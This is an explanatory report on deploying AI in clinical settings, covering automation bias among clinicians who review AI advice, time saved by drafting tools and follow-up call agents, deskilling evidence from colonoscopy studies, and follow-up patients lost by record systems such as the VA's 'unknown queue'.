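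Rare errors do less harm overall, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology in which the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings. By the trial's strict definition, pathologists harmed a diagnosis by adopting the AI's wrong answer 12 times. With the AI's help, they also got 477 readings right that they had got wrong without it.

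The evidence that time pressure makes clinicians miss errors is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample, saw an AI's estimate and could then change their own. In about 7% of 560 assessments, wrong advice led them to reverse a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25%. This rate was the same with and without time pressure, but the pathologists' estimates were less accurate when they had to hurry. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, far longer than clinicians spend on a routine message.

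Reviewers of follow-up calls are also at a disadvantage because they usually see only what the agent recorded, whereas the pathologists could look at the slide again. A nurse who reads "mild breathlessness" in a report can't hear that the patient had to stop for air mid-sentence. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify, so a reviewer with only a summary may be both less able to find an error and less inclined to look for one.

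Reviewers can find some of what a summary leaves out by reading the transcript. In one case, g-AMIE left a patient's upper-right abdominal pain out of its note and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely, but a reviewer could find the pain in the transcript. However, g-AMIE covered only 64.2% of the warning symptoms that the scenario writers had listed, and reviewers can't learn about the rest from a transcript. Reviewers in the g-AMIE study wanted more ways to contact the patient directly.

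### What helps reviewers

Recording one's own judgement before seeing the AI's protects only partly against anchoring. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then read an answer from an AI called CORA and decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but in 17 of the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and CORA was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer. The pathologists who estimated tumour cells had also given their own estimates first.

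*What's the Difference?* (2026) describes another difficulty, "false confirmation", in which a pathologist whose first judgement is wrong becomes more attached to it when the AI happens to make the same mistake. Surprisingly, time pressure weakened this effect. Whether the clinician or the AI gives an opinion first may also matter less than one would expect. In a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

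Even so, if nurses record their first judgement, a clinic can see when the agent changed a nurse's mind and whether the change was right. This takes a lot of time for calls, because the nurse has to listen to each one instead of reading the report. At the invented clinic, doing this for a tenth of all calls would take about 133 hours a year.

Showing sources has a larger effect, helping physicians when the agent is right and misleading them when it is wrong. CORA cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians whether the citations supported its answer. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians adopted its answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a citation supported it, and 34% if they didn't. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer 92% of the time if no citation seemed to support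 CORA, but only 34.8% if one did. The last figure is eight of 23 decisions, and physicians who found a citation convincing may already have been unsure, but a source that seems to support a wrong answer is still dangerous.

The best source for checking a follow-up agent's report is the recording of the call, which is more direct evidence than a textbook citation. If the report linked each answer to its moment in the recording, a nurse could catch reversals like the ones about floaters in Maastricht. No published trial seems to have tested such links.

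Explanations of the AI's reasoning have a mixed record. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses did not reliably help, and radiologists chose its first entry 63% to 80% of the time when that entry was wrong. When GPT-4 gave a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, they followed wrong advice only 25% to 31% of the time.

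Step-by-step reasoning may help largely because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned that way. The advantage disappeared when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who had been held back by a misleading answer did no better after they saw the model's reasoning. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased recommendations.

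Warnings about uncertainty have the most direct support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 trained physicians six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a score and traffic light for each recommendation. The traffic light was based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

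The trial can't show which part of the package worked. Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to spot, because the researchers inserted them into an answer the model had not given. If all the models miss the same naturally occurring error, the light will be green, and the reviewer may trust the mistake more than she would have without the light.

Checklists for omissions and limits on review volume have much weaker support, because trials of either among people who review AI-drafted messages or follow-up reports are hard to find. A checklist makes sense because reviewers easily miss omissions. For example, before approving a reply about a vomiting child, a reviewer could be required to state whether the parent mentioned unusual thirst, frequent urination or fast breathing, and whether the draft responds to it. The list should be short and specific to the symptom, or reviewers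 will tick every box without reading.

Limiting how many reports each nurse reviews is a more speculative fix, because the results on time pressure are mixed. The invented clinic produces about 40 reports per working day, so a limit of 20 per nurse would require two nurses to share the work and prevent the clinic from giving it all to whoever is least busy. Shorter reports might help as much, since the reviewers of g-AMIE spent much of their effort cutting text. A clinic can test any change by adding test cases with planted errors to the queue and checking whether reviewers catch more of them.

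### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Under European law, developers have to help with this problem. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. It also requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits and detect unexpected performance.

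*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of the Act naming the bias explicitly. The trials suggest that awareness of the bias offers only limited protection. The physicians in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about language models and how to question them, but wrong advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but a warning in a user manual is unlikely to do more. A link to the recording or a well-tested uncertainty rating would give reviewers something to act on.

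The requirement does not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation. Mondaq lists medical devices among those products. A follow-up agent that decides which patients need a clinician may well count as a medical device, in which case the later date would apply. One that only books appointments probably wouldn't be high-risk.

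## Whether reliance frees clinicians' time or displaces their judgement

Reviewing an agent's work takes time, and saving time is much of the reason for having one. Hughes reported that the share of calls going directly to triage nurses fell by nearly two-thirds in Duke Cancer Institute's pilot of its voice agent, Sage. *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload* (Yesil, 2026) gives the share as 75% before and 26% after. Sage, built by Ellipsis Health, collects details from callers and filters out requests that are not clinical. Yesil also reports a projected saving of 7,200 hours of triage staff time a year, or about 17 hours a week at each of the institute's eight sites.

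Out of 1,000 calls, about 750 used to go directly to a nurse and 260 now do. Nurses may still speak to some of the other 740 callers after the agent has taken their details, so their workload may have fallen by less than two-thirds.

Neither figure measures safety. Yesil argues that hospitals should also track how accurate escalations are and what happens to patients, because even a low fever can mean a life-threatening infection in someone on chemotherapy.

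The figures also don't record what the nurses did with the time. Seventeen hours a week is about half a full-time job. A site could use it to phone patients with severe side effects or leave a half-time post empty when someone resigns, and the projected saving would be the same.

Work can also move to a colleague. DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute, reports that the endocrinology division set up a team of nurses to intercept the hundreds of portal messages arriving each week. This protected the physicians' inboxes but gave the nurses a substantial new workload, which a clinic would miss if it counted only the time its physicians saved.

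### What drafted replies save

Researchers have measured time more closely for AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Stanford Health Care tried such drafts for five weeks in the summer of 2023. The 162 clinicians used an average of 20% of the drafts available to them and spent as long on their replies as before. But among the 73 who completed surveys before and after the pilot, the average task load score fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, and work exhaustion also fell. The pilot had no comparison group, and clinicians who liked the drafts may have been more willing to fill in the second survey.

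Stanford's pilot was too small to detect a modest time saving. If each draft that clinicians used had saved 20 seconds, the average time per reply would have fallen by at most four seconds, well within the pilot's margin of error of about 17 seconds either way.

TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes an analysis by New York University researchers of more than 55,000 messages from October 2023 to August 2024. Clinicians who started from an AI draft responded about 20 seconds (7%) faster. However, they chose when to use a draft, and probably did so more often for simple messages, which take less time anyway.

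Clinicians may lose more time reading drafts they don't use than they save with the drafts they do use. The NYU researchers estimate that reading both the patient's message and a draft takes 135% longer than reading the message alone. If a message takes 30 seconds to read, the draft takes about another 40. A clinician who reads five drafts and uses one saves 20 seconds on that reply but spends 160 seconds reading the other four. The researchers could not tell how often clinicians read drafts they didn't use, so the real loss may be much smaller. They suggest generating drafts only for the kinds of messages where clinicians tend to use them.

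Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes the largest of these analyses, a study of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians, presented in July 2026. The researchers compared AI-generated replies with what clinicians would write. The AI's replies were often too long, left out follow-up questions or included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. The researchers concluded that physicians may spend more time editing a draft than writing the reply themselves, but they measured editing, not the time it took, which they left to future work.

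Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, says colleagues report that drafts save them about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that a draft helps substantially only if physicians edit less than 30% of it. The team also trained models on a mixture of physicians' and AI replies, and Burdick thinks the better drafts could save a busy clinician an hour or two a day. At the 20 seconds saved per reply at NYU, a clinician would have to send 180 replies to save one hour.

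*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found inconsistent time savings across 35 studies of drafted replies, although many clinicians felt that their burden had fallen. Clinicians may find correcting a draft less tiring than writing a reply from scratch, even if it takes as long. That relief has some value, but it doesn't free time that a hospital could use to staff another clinic. The Stanford and NYU results come from 2023 and 2024 models, and better drafts could save more time.

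### The invented clinic's hours

A follow-up agent can save far more time than a drafting tool, because a clinician still reads each draft but nobody needs to listen to a call that the agent closes without escalating. Suppose the invented clinic's ten nurses used to phone all 10,000 patients and now phone only those the agent escalates, and each call takes ten minutes.

| | Nurses phone everyone | Nurses phone escalated patients |
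|---|---|---|
| Calls a year | 10,000 | 1,255 |
| Nurse hours a year | 1,667 | 209 |
| Share of calls with a real problem | 3% | 23% |
| Healthy patients phoned, per nurse | 970 | 97 |
| Patients with a real problem, per nurse | 30 | 28 or 29 |

The clinic saves 1,458 hours, or 87% of the nurses' time on these calls, before subtracting any time spent checking the agent. Listening to a tenth of the closed calls would use 117 of those hours.

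Calling patients who hang up could use far more of the time saved. If patients hung up as often as the people who answered WellSpan's mammogram calls, and nurses phoned everyone who hung up, the nurses would need about 873 hours instead of 209. The agent would still save nearly half of their time, but a manager who had planned for 209 hours would be badly short of staff.

Ten minutes is also too short for many escalated calls. If a call takes 30 minutes when the patient has a real problem and ten minutes otherwise, the nurses need 304 hours for the escalated patients, almost 50% more than the plan allowed. This barely changes the saving, since they would have made nearly all of those long calls without the agent too. But the average call time rises from 10.6 minutes to 14.5, so the nurses would appear to be getting slower to a clinic that judges them by that average.

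The work also gets harder. A nurse used to have about 32 uneventful conversations for each patient with a problem, and now she has between three and four. Even the uneventful ones are seldom plain recoveries, because the agent escalated each patient for a reason, such as an unclear answer or a symptom that turned out to be harmless. An hour of these calls is probably more tiring than an hour of calls to people who are mostly doing well. Managers who fill the freed hours with more escalated patients should allow for that.

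### What happens to the decisions

The saved hours don't show whether clinicians still use their judgement. That depends on which decisions they have stopped making.

When the agent closes a call, it makes a decision the nurse used to make, such as whether the man with the hernia repair is recovering normally. She may never learn that there was anything to decide. The agent closes 8,745 calls a year this way at the hypothetical clinic. In all but 15 of them the patient loses nothing medically, which is a good argument for letting the agent do it.

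Prior review narrows the clinician's decision. A doctor who renews a man's blood-pressure tablets herself may notice that nobody has measured his blood pressure for a year, and wonder whether he still needs the same dose. If software asks her only to approve or reject the renewal, nothing prompts her to consider this, though she still can. In an example from the Dartmouth researchers, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea, and the AI drafted a reply about adjusting her diet. Her physician deleted that and asked whether she could be pregnant. Most of the physicians who reviewed Biro's faulty drafts didn't look beyond the text in this way.

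Clinicians can also shift their attention to sicker patients, as hospitals hope. A nurse who no longer makes 30 routine calls has time to ask a breathless man how he slept, ring his daughter and get him an appointment that afternoon. She makes more difficult decisions than before, and probably better ones. But the agent has still chosen which patients get this attention, so the 15 it missed don't benefit from her extra time.

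The same nurse may experience all of these changes in one morning. Nurses clearly still exercise judgement, so a clinic has to ask which decisions they no longer make, and whether they could make them again if the agent failed.

### Polish colonoscopists after AI

*Deskilling* is when a clinician loses the ability to do a task unaided after it has been automated. The best-known evidence for it in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

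Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

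After doctors began using AI in colonoscopies, their detection rate without it fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI help become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was also looking for polyps.

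Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have spent less time on each inspection, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on inspection times. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients, so the adjustment could not fully account for a change in the mix of patients.

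The detection rate with AI switched on is a further reason for doubt. In randomised trials, AI raises detection by about eight percentage points, but doctors using AI in the Polish centres found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. They may have become less careful even with the AI on, though a change in the patients or the pace of work would also explain why both rates were low.

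The fall was uneven too. The rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors, and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. If those five women had kept their earlier rate, the overall fall would have been about two percentage points instead of six. The centre with the highest starting rate (39.7%) also had the largest fall, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge may reflect the end of an unusually good period there. The number of advanced adenomas (those most likely to become cancer) found per colonoscopy did not change, but they were too rare for a firm comparison.

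The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in this study. It calls the result an early signal and notes that, because the study covered three-month periods in one country, seasonal variation or longer trends could explain it.

### Attempts to find the same effect

A later Norwegian trial did not find lasting deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Pedersen and colleagues counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that, unlike adenoma detection, doesn't require a laboratory result.

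| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Three of the experienced doctors had a lower rate at the end than at the start, and three had a higher one. The odds ratio for finding a polyp after AI compared with before was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12) in the Norwegian study and 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) in the Polish one. The Norwegian result is therefore hard to reconcile with a loss as large as the Polish estimate, but it is consistent with a smaller one.

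The two studies also addressed different questions, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors no longer have the AI. Among the less experienced doctors, ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill, because an average of about 17 months passed between their first and last phases. Some of them also performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and one performed only 14.

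A study by Okumura and colleagues resembles the Polish one more closely because it examined colonoscopies done without AI after a hospital had introduced it. According to Pedersen and colleagues, detection without AI did not decline over three years, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal. But doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, so the result doesn't rule out an early loss that later practice made up for.

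Together, the colonoscopy studies suggest that doctors may temporarily become less attentive, but that experienced doctors are unlikely to lose much skill permanently. A trial in which doctors switched between AI and unaided work in random order, as Budzyń and colleagues recommend, would be much more convincing than any of these studies.

### From colonoscopy to the telephone

These results carry over to follow-up calls only loosely. A colonoscopist who uses AI still performs the whole examination, whereas a nurse whose clinic uses an agent doesn't make the routine call at all. If colonoscopists lose something because they expect the software to point out what they miss, the closest equivalent is a nurse who phones an escalated patient with the agent's report in front of her. She may ask about the flagged wound and forget to ask about his breathing.

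The danger with closed calls is that nurses lack practice. The Polish doctors still performed nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after it arrived, while the invented clinic's nurses make no routine calls unless someone reserves some for them, so the nurses could lose more skill. But they still talk to patients all day, and asking about fever is a more general skill than spotting a flat growth on a moving image. A nurse who also works on a surgical ward will probably forget very little.

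The nurse may lose the ability to pick out a patient with a problem when nobody has flagged him. She still speaks to 28 or 29 such patients a year, almost as many as before, so she stays in practice at managing them. But she used to find each of them among about 32 others who were fine, and the agent now finds them for her. If the clinic cut its team from ten nurses to two, each would speak to more than 140 patients with problems a year and become very good at managing them, but would get no practice at finding them.

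A clinic would also have trouble noticing the loss. Colonoscopists have a detection rate because a laboratory confirms what they remove, but nurses who phone patients have no comparable measure unless someone creates one.

### What a routine call teaches

A nurse on a routine call hears things that no script covers. Suppose a patient says her knee is fine, then mentions that she has been sleeping downstairs because her husband, who used to help her up the stairs, is now in hospital. Her answers to scripted questions about pain, fever and the wound would suggest a good recovery, but a nurse would probably also ask whether anyone is helping her at home, for example with the shopping.

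A nurse who makes the follow-up calls can also notice patterns across them. If four patients in a fortnight misread the same line of the discharge leaflet and stop their blood thinners too early, a nurse who phoned all four will notice. An agent could detect the pattern too, perhaps sooner, but only if it records what patients say outside the script and somebody reviews the record. Nurses can miss it too if ten of them share the calls, because each of the four patients may speak to a different nurse.

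Nurses who make routine follow-up calls learn, above all, what normal recovery sounds like. After several hundred calls, a nurse knows how sore patients usually are a week after a hernia repair and notices an unusual answer. Nurses who start after an agent takes over the calls may never acquire this knowledge, which their experienced colleagues already have.

The agent does help the new colleague learn efficiently how complications present. She now meets 30 patients with real problems in about 132 escalations, instead of about 1,000 calls. But because nearly a quarter of the patients she meets have a problem, she may come to think recovery goes wrong that often. If the agent then fails for a week and she has to phone everyone, she may send far too many people to hospital.

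Research on colonoscopy trainees is mixed. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on quality measures, but it included only six endoscopists. In Norway, Pedersen and colleagues found that the less experienced doctors detected clearly more polyps while the AI was on. After it was removed, the doctors showed no reliable improvement over their starting point once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. A supervisor who watches trainees only while they have AI help could easily credit them with improvements that came from the AI.

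One inexpensive remedy is to have trainees listen to recordings of closed calls and write down their own decision before they see the agent's. They would hear ordinary recoveries, and a supervisor could discuss the disagreements with them. But they would still have to phone patients themselves to learn which question to ask next, because in the recordings the agent has already asked the questions.

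### Telling the outcomes apart

To find out whether an agent has freed time for patients, a clinic should record how nurses spend their hours before the agent starts and again some months later. The invented clinic's 1,458 hours are most of one full-time nurse's working year. If managers remove a post, hardly any of that time is left for sicker patients. If they keep it, the records should show whether the hours went into longer calls to escalated patients, shorter waits for a call back, more home visits, or work unrelated to follow-up. If none of these has changed and the nurses are as busy as before, the time has probably gone into correcting the agent's records and dealing with its false escalations.

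The clinic needs to test ability separately. It could give its nurses seeded test cases, either recordings or staged calls, without the agent's report, once before launch and again a year later. If the nurses recognise 90% of patients with a problem at the start, the clinic needs about 200 judgements of such patients in each round, or 20 per nurse, for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 80%. It should include an equal number of healthy patients so that nobody can score well by flagging everyone. At eight minutes per recording, each round takes about 53 hours of nurses' time. That is a real expense, but without the test the clinic would have to wait for an outage to learn whether its nurses can still do the job.

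A lower score after a year wouldn't prove that the agent caused the decline. Experienced nurses may have left, or the second set of cases may have been harder. The Polish study is difficult to interpret for similar reasons. A clinic with several teams can get better evidence by giving the agent to some teams first and testing all of them at the same time.

*Override rates*, the share of cases in which a clinician decides differently from the agent, take less work to collect but are easier to misread. At the invented clinic, nurses should overrule the 77% of escalations that are false alarms. If the rate fell to 60%, the agent might have become more accurate, or the nurses might have started booking appointments for healthy people because the agent had flagged them. The clinic can tell which by checking how many of the booked patients needed care.

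Overrides of closed calls deserve at least as much attention. A nurse overrides a closed call when she phones a patient the agent has passed, perhaps because she remembers him from the ward and thinks he would never admit to being in pain. The clinic should count these calls and record what the nurses find. With 15 missed escalations a year, a team that never makes such a call has either stopped looking or has no time to look. For drafted replies, it is useful to count how often clinicians add a question or change the advice, as the physician who asked about pregnancy did, and to leave out changes to the greeting, which are weak evidence of judgement.

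### Reserving calls for staff

To keep its nurses attentive, a clinic can also have them take over the routine calls one day a month, which would reserve about 5% of calls for them. For the invented clinic, that means 500 calls and 83 hours a year. If the clinic also listens to a tenth of the closed calls and runs one round of test cases, it still saves about 1,200 of the original 1,667 hours.

If the 500 calls are spread evenly, each of the ten nurses gets 50 a year, including one or two with patients who need a clinician. That is enough to remind a nurse what an ordinary recovery sounds like, but it gives her hardly any practice at spotting a problem. Doubling the share of calls to 10% would give each nurse three such patients. Test cases are a far more efficient way to practise detection, because the clinic can decide how many of the patients have a problem.

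The colonoscopy research gives little support for reserved calls. If the Polish result is real, doctors' detection fell even though they did almost half of their examinations without AI, so reserving 5% of calls may not protect anyone. The Norwegian result is more encouraging, but those doctors stopped using the AI completely for the last phase. A nurse who makes one routine call a week among many escalations is in a different position from both groups.

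Reserving some follow-up calls for clinicians makes more sense if the calls go to those who most need the practice. Two new nurses could make 250 calls each, enough for each to hear the usual range of recoveries and speak to seven or eight patients with a problem. The clinic should choose the patients at random before the agent phones anyone. Staff will tend to pick patients who are pleasant to talk to, and a nurse who calls after the agent may simply confirm its report.

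A clinic still needs spare staff in case the agent fails. Phoning every patient takes 32 hours a week, while phoning only the escalated patients takes four. A clinic that has kept only those four hours of staff time could therefore reach about one patient in eight without the agent, however skilled its nurses still are.

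## Finding patients whom the follow-up system has dropped

The clinic would notice within a day if the agent stopped working altogether, but it could take years to notice that a working agent never receives the names of certain patients.

In a *delivery failure*, the call does not reach the patient or its result does not reach a nurse, so the agent's judgement makes no difference. After a man's hernia repair, for example, a wrong operation code may keep him off the call list, or the phone number on file may belong to a flat he left last year. His voicemail may answer and the software may log the call as done. Or the agent may reach him and correctly escalate his fever, but send the message to the inbox of a nurse who has changed jobs.

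Listening to recordings is a poor way to find these failures because many of the patients never had a call. Suppose a wrong code keeps another 500 patients off the invented clinic's list. If 3% of them need a clinician, the same share as among the clinic's other patients, that is 15 people, as many as the agent misses through errors of judgement in a year. A nurse could listen to all 10,000 recordings without hearing any of the 500. When nobody reads an escalation, there is a recording, but the call sounds fine because the agent asked the right questions and made the right decision.

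Losses at each step of follow-up compound. Suppose 95% of the patients due a call are on the list, the agent completes calls with 98% of those, it escalates 95% of the ones who need a clinician, and nurses read 99% of the escalations. Then 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.88, so the system fails to connect 12% of the patients who need a clinician with one. Raising the agent's escalation rate for these patients from 95% to 99% would increase the 88% to 91%, while listing every patient due a call would increase it to 92% without any change to the agent.

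### Lost orders at Veterans Affairs

The best-documented delivery failures come from hospital record systems that did not use AI. In October 2020 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) began using a new electronic health record from Cerner, which Oracle later bought, at its medical centre in Spokane, Washington. *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022), a report by the VA Office of Inspector General, examines what happened to doctors' orders.

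A doctor who ordered a follow-up appointment had to pick from a drop-down list of every location at the facility, including some that the software could not match to that kind of order. If the doctor picked one of those, the software accepted the order as successful but sent it to a holding list called the "unknown queue", and the department that should have booked the patient did not receive the order. Staff at the medical centre could not see the queue and relied on a Cerner employee to send them a daily report.

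Doctors therefore assumed that the schedulers had their orders, and the schedulers had no reason to think any were missing. The problem came to light when some patients asked about radiology appointments that nobody had scheduled. A radiology technician reported it four days after the launch, and Cerner's service desk investigated the next day and found more than 2,000 lost orders.

The problem continued after its early discovery, and by the end of June 2021 the software had failed to deliver 8,531 radiology orders and 2,512 others. VA OIG counted orders rather than patients, and one patient had 29 of them. Clinicians assessed 1,286 of the cases for harm and identified 149 adverse events, of which two were major, 52 moderate and 95 minor. In one of the major cases, a psychiatrist had asked for a follow-up visit in four weeks with a homeless veteran at risk of suicide, but nobody booked it.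 Six weeks after the first appointment, the veteran phoned a crisis line with a plan for self-harm and was then admitted to a psychiatric ward.

Cerner removed the unmatched locations in September 2021 and added a warning for doctors in February 2022. In June 2022, twenty months after the launch, a VA official told the inspectors that the work was complete and that the queue held 28 orders on average. The inspectors had checked the queue themselves that morning and found 522 orders from six medical centres. A clinic that counts its own dropped patients should have someone outside the project repeat the count now and then.

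The department's deputy secretary argued that orders mostly go unfilled because of human error, such as mistakes in data entry. The inspectors replied that the old record system alerted doctors to an invalid order and would not let them sign it. A clinic that connects a follow-up agent to its records also has to choose how the software handles invalid entries. If a patient has no usable phone number, the software can put her on a list of exceptions, which is safe only if somebody reads it, or return her details to a named member of staff.

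### Unsent letters in Newcastle

Newcastle Hospitals, an English hospital trust, lost letters about patients' care, many of them meant for family doctors. The problem affected letters that needed a second sign-off from a senior clinician, according to Computing's *24,000 letters to patients lost by NHS hospital*, which cites the BBC. If that clinician didn't switch to the status of "signing clinician", the letter stayed in a folder.

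Clinicians inside the trust could still open these letters in the record system, according to the minutes in Newcastle Hospitals' *Public Trust Board of Directors’ Meeting* (2023). A surgeon who saw a finished letter there would probably have assumed that the patient's family doctor had also received it.

In *The Newcastle upon Tyne Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust Inspection report*, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates English hospitals, reported a backlog of 25,315 letters across all the trust's clinical divisions. The oldest dated from 2018. The cardiothoracic department had 2,399 of the letters. Half of those were from 2023, although managers had been working on the department's backlog since March of that year.

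Unlike the doctors in Spokane, many people in Newcastle knew about part of the problem. The trust had put it on its risk register in August 2020. Two years later several family practices reported delays, and the trust found that 7,200 letters had gone out at the same time. The regulator, CQC, calls this a missed opportunity to check for a wider problem. The trust established the full scale only in September 2023, after a whistleblower told CQC about the cardiothoracic letters and CQC demanded figures.

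The trust's chief operating officer told the board that the problem was "not a digital issue but a procedural issue". Some of the letters were duplicates or out of date, so fewer patients were at risk than there were letters. In a public statement, Newcastle Hospitals said it was reviewing 24,000 documents, less than 0.3% of its patient contacts. Many of those contacts probably never needed a letter, so the share of letters that went unsent must have been higher.

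Missed follow-up can harm patients. At the same trust, CQC found that about 2,000 eye patients had not had follow-up appointments within the recommended time, and six of them had suffered irreversible harm.

### Failures in 2026

Record systems still lose track of patients. Sharp (2026) reported in *Hospital discharge letter crisis a “risk to patient safety”* that about 7,300 hospital discharge letters in Jersey failed to reach family doctors because of a fault in the software linking the doctors' computers to the hospital's. Love Ballymena's *Encompass failures affected 44,657 referrals, including 1,423 for suspected cancer* (2026) describes communication failures in Northern Ireland's shared health record. Dresti (2026) reports in *Electronic referrals for ongoing care* that England's health safety investigators are looking at patients who "disappear" from electronic worklists. None of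 these accounts attributes the problems to AI, but a follow-up agent that takes its call list from such a system would miss the same patients.

No published report from 2025 or 2026 seems to describe an AI follow-up agent that dropped patients in this way. Agents may have avoided the problem so far, or clinics may not have looked for it. The closest case involves Emma, an AI receptionist that answers calls at clinics in South Yorkshire. *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the manager of a local patients' watchdog, who said Emma could not always understand broad Yorkshire accents. One patient reported hanging up and "not bothering to try and book an appointment".

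The clinics say that Emma can take many calls at once and removes the wait on the phone. This may well help more patients than Emma deters, and a handful of complaints isn't enough to show whether it does. But a clinic that counts only the appointments Emma books would never learn about callers who gave up.

### Reconciliation step by step

*Reconciliation* means comparing an independent list of patients who were due follow-up with a record of what each received. Because the comparison starts from a list of patients rather than a list of calls, it also identifies patients who were never called.

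The list of patients due for follow-up must come from a source that the agent doesn't control and that did not supply its call list. After surgery, the operating theatre's log of finished operations is a good choice. For patients discharged from a ward, the clinic could use the bed register, and for a change of medicine, the pharmacy's dispensing record. Rerunning the search that produced the agent's call list would not help, because a patient with the wrong code would be missing from both results.

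A simple program can then match each patient to a completed contact. It should match on hospital number and date of operation, since two patients may share a name. The clinic also needs a strict definition of "completed", for example that the patient confirmed her identity and answered every question. The completion rate for WellSpan Health's mammogram calls would be 46% if every connected call counted, but 25% if only finished conversations did.

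Some patients have no completed call for a good reason, such as having died, returned to hospital or declined to take part. They should stay on the list with the reason beside their name, because if staff can delete these patients, they can also delete those who are merely hard to reach.

The next step is to match every escalation to something a clinician did about it, such as a call back, an appointment or a note explaining why the patient needed neither. Confirmation that the message arrived isn't enough, as the VA's doctors also received confirmation of orders that nobody acted on. An opened message is weak evidence too, because a nurse may open it at the end of a shift, plan to deal with it in the morning and then forget.

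Each gap needs a time limit and an owner. The invented clinic might choose these:

| Gap | Time limit | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Patient had an operation but isn't on the agent's list | Next working day | Scheduling manager |
| Patient is on the list but has no completed call | Two days after the call was due | Follow-up nurse |
| Urgent escalation has no recorded action | 30 minutes | Nurse in charge of the shift |
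| Other escalation has no recorded action | 24 hours | Nurse in charge of the shift |

These limits are a matter of judgement, and a clinic that phones people with heart failure may want shorter ones. The owner should be a person with a named deputy, not a committee or a shared mailbox. Newcastle's entry on the risk register shows what can happen otherwise. It stood there for three years with two actions attached, both due in 2023.

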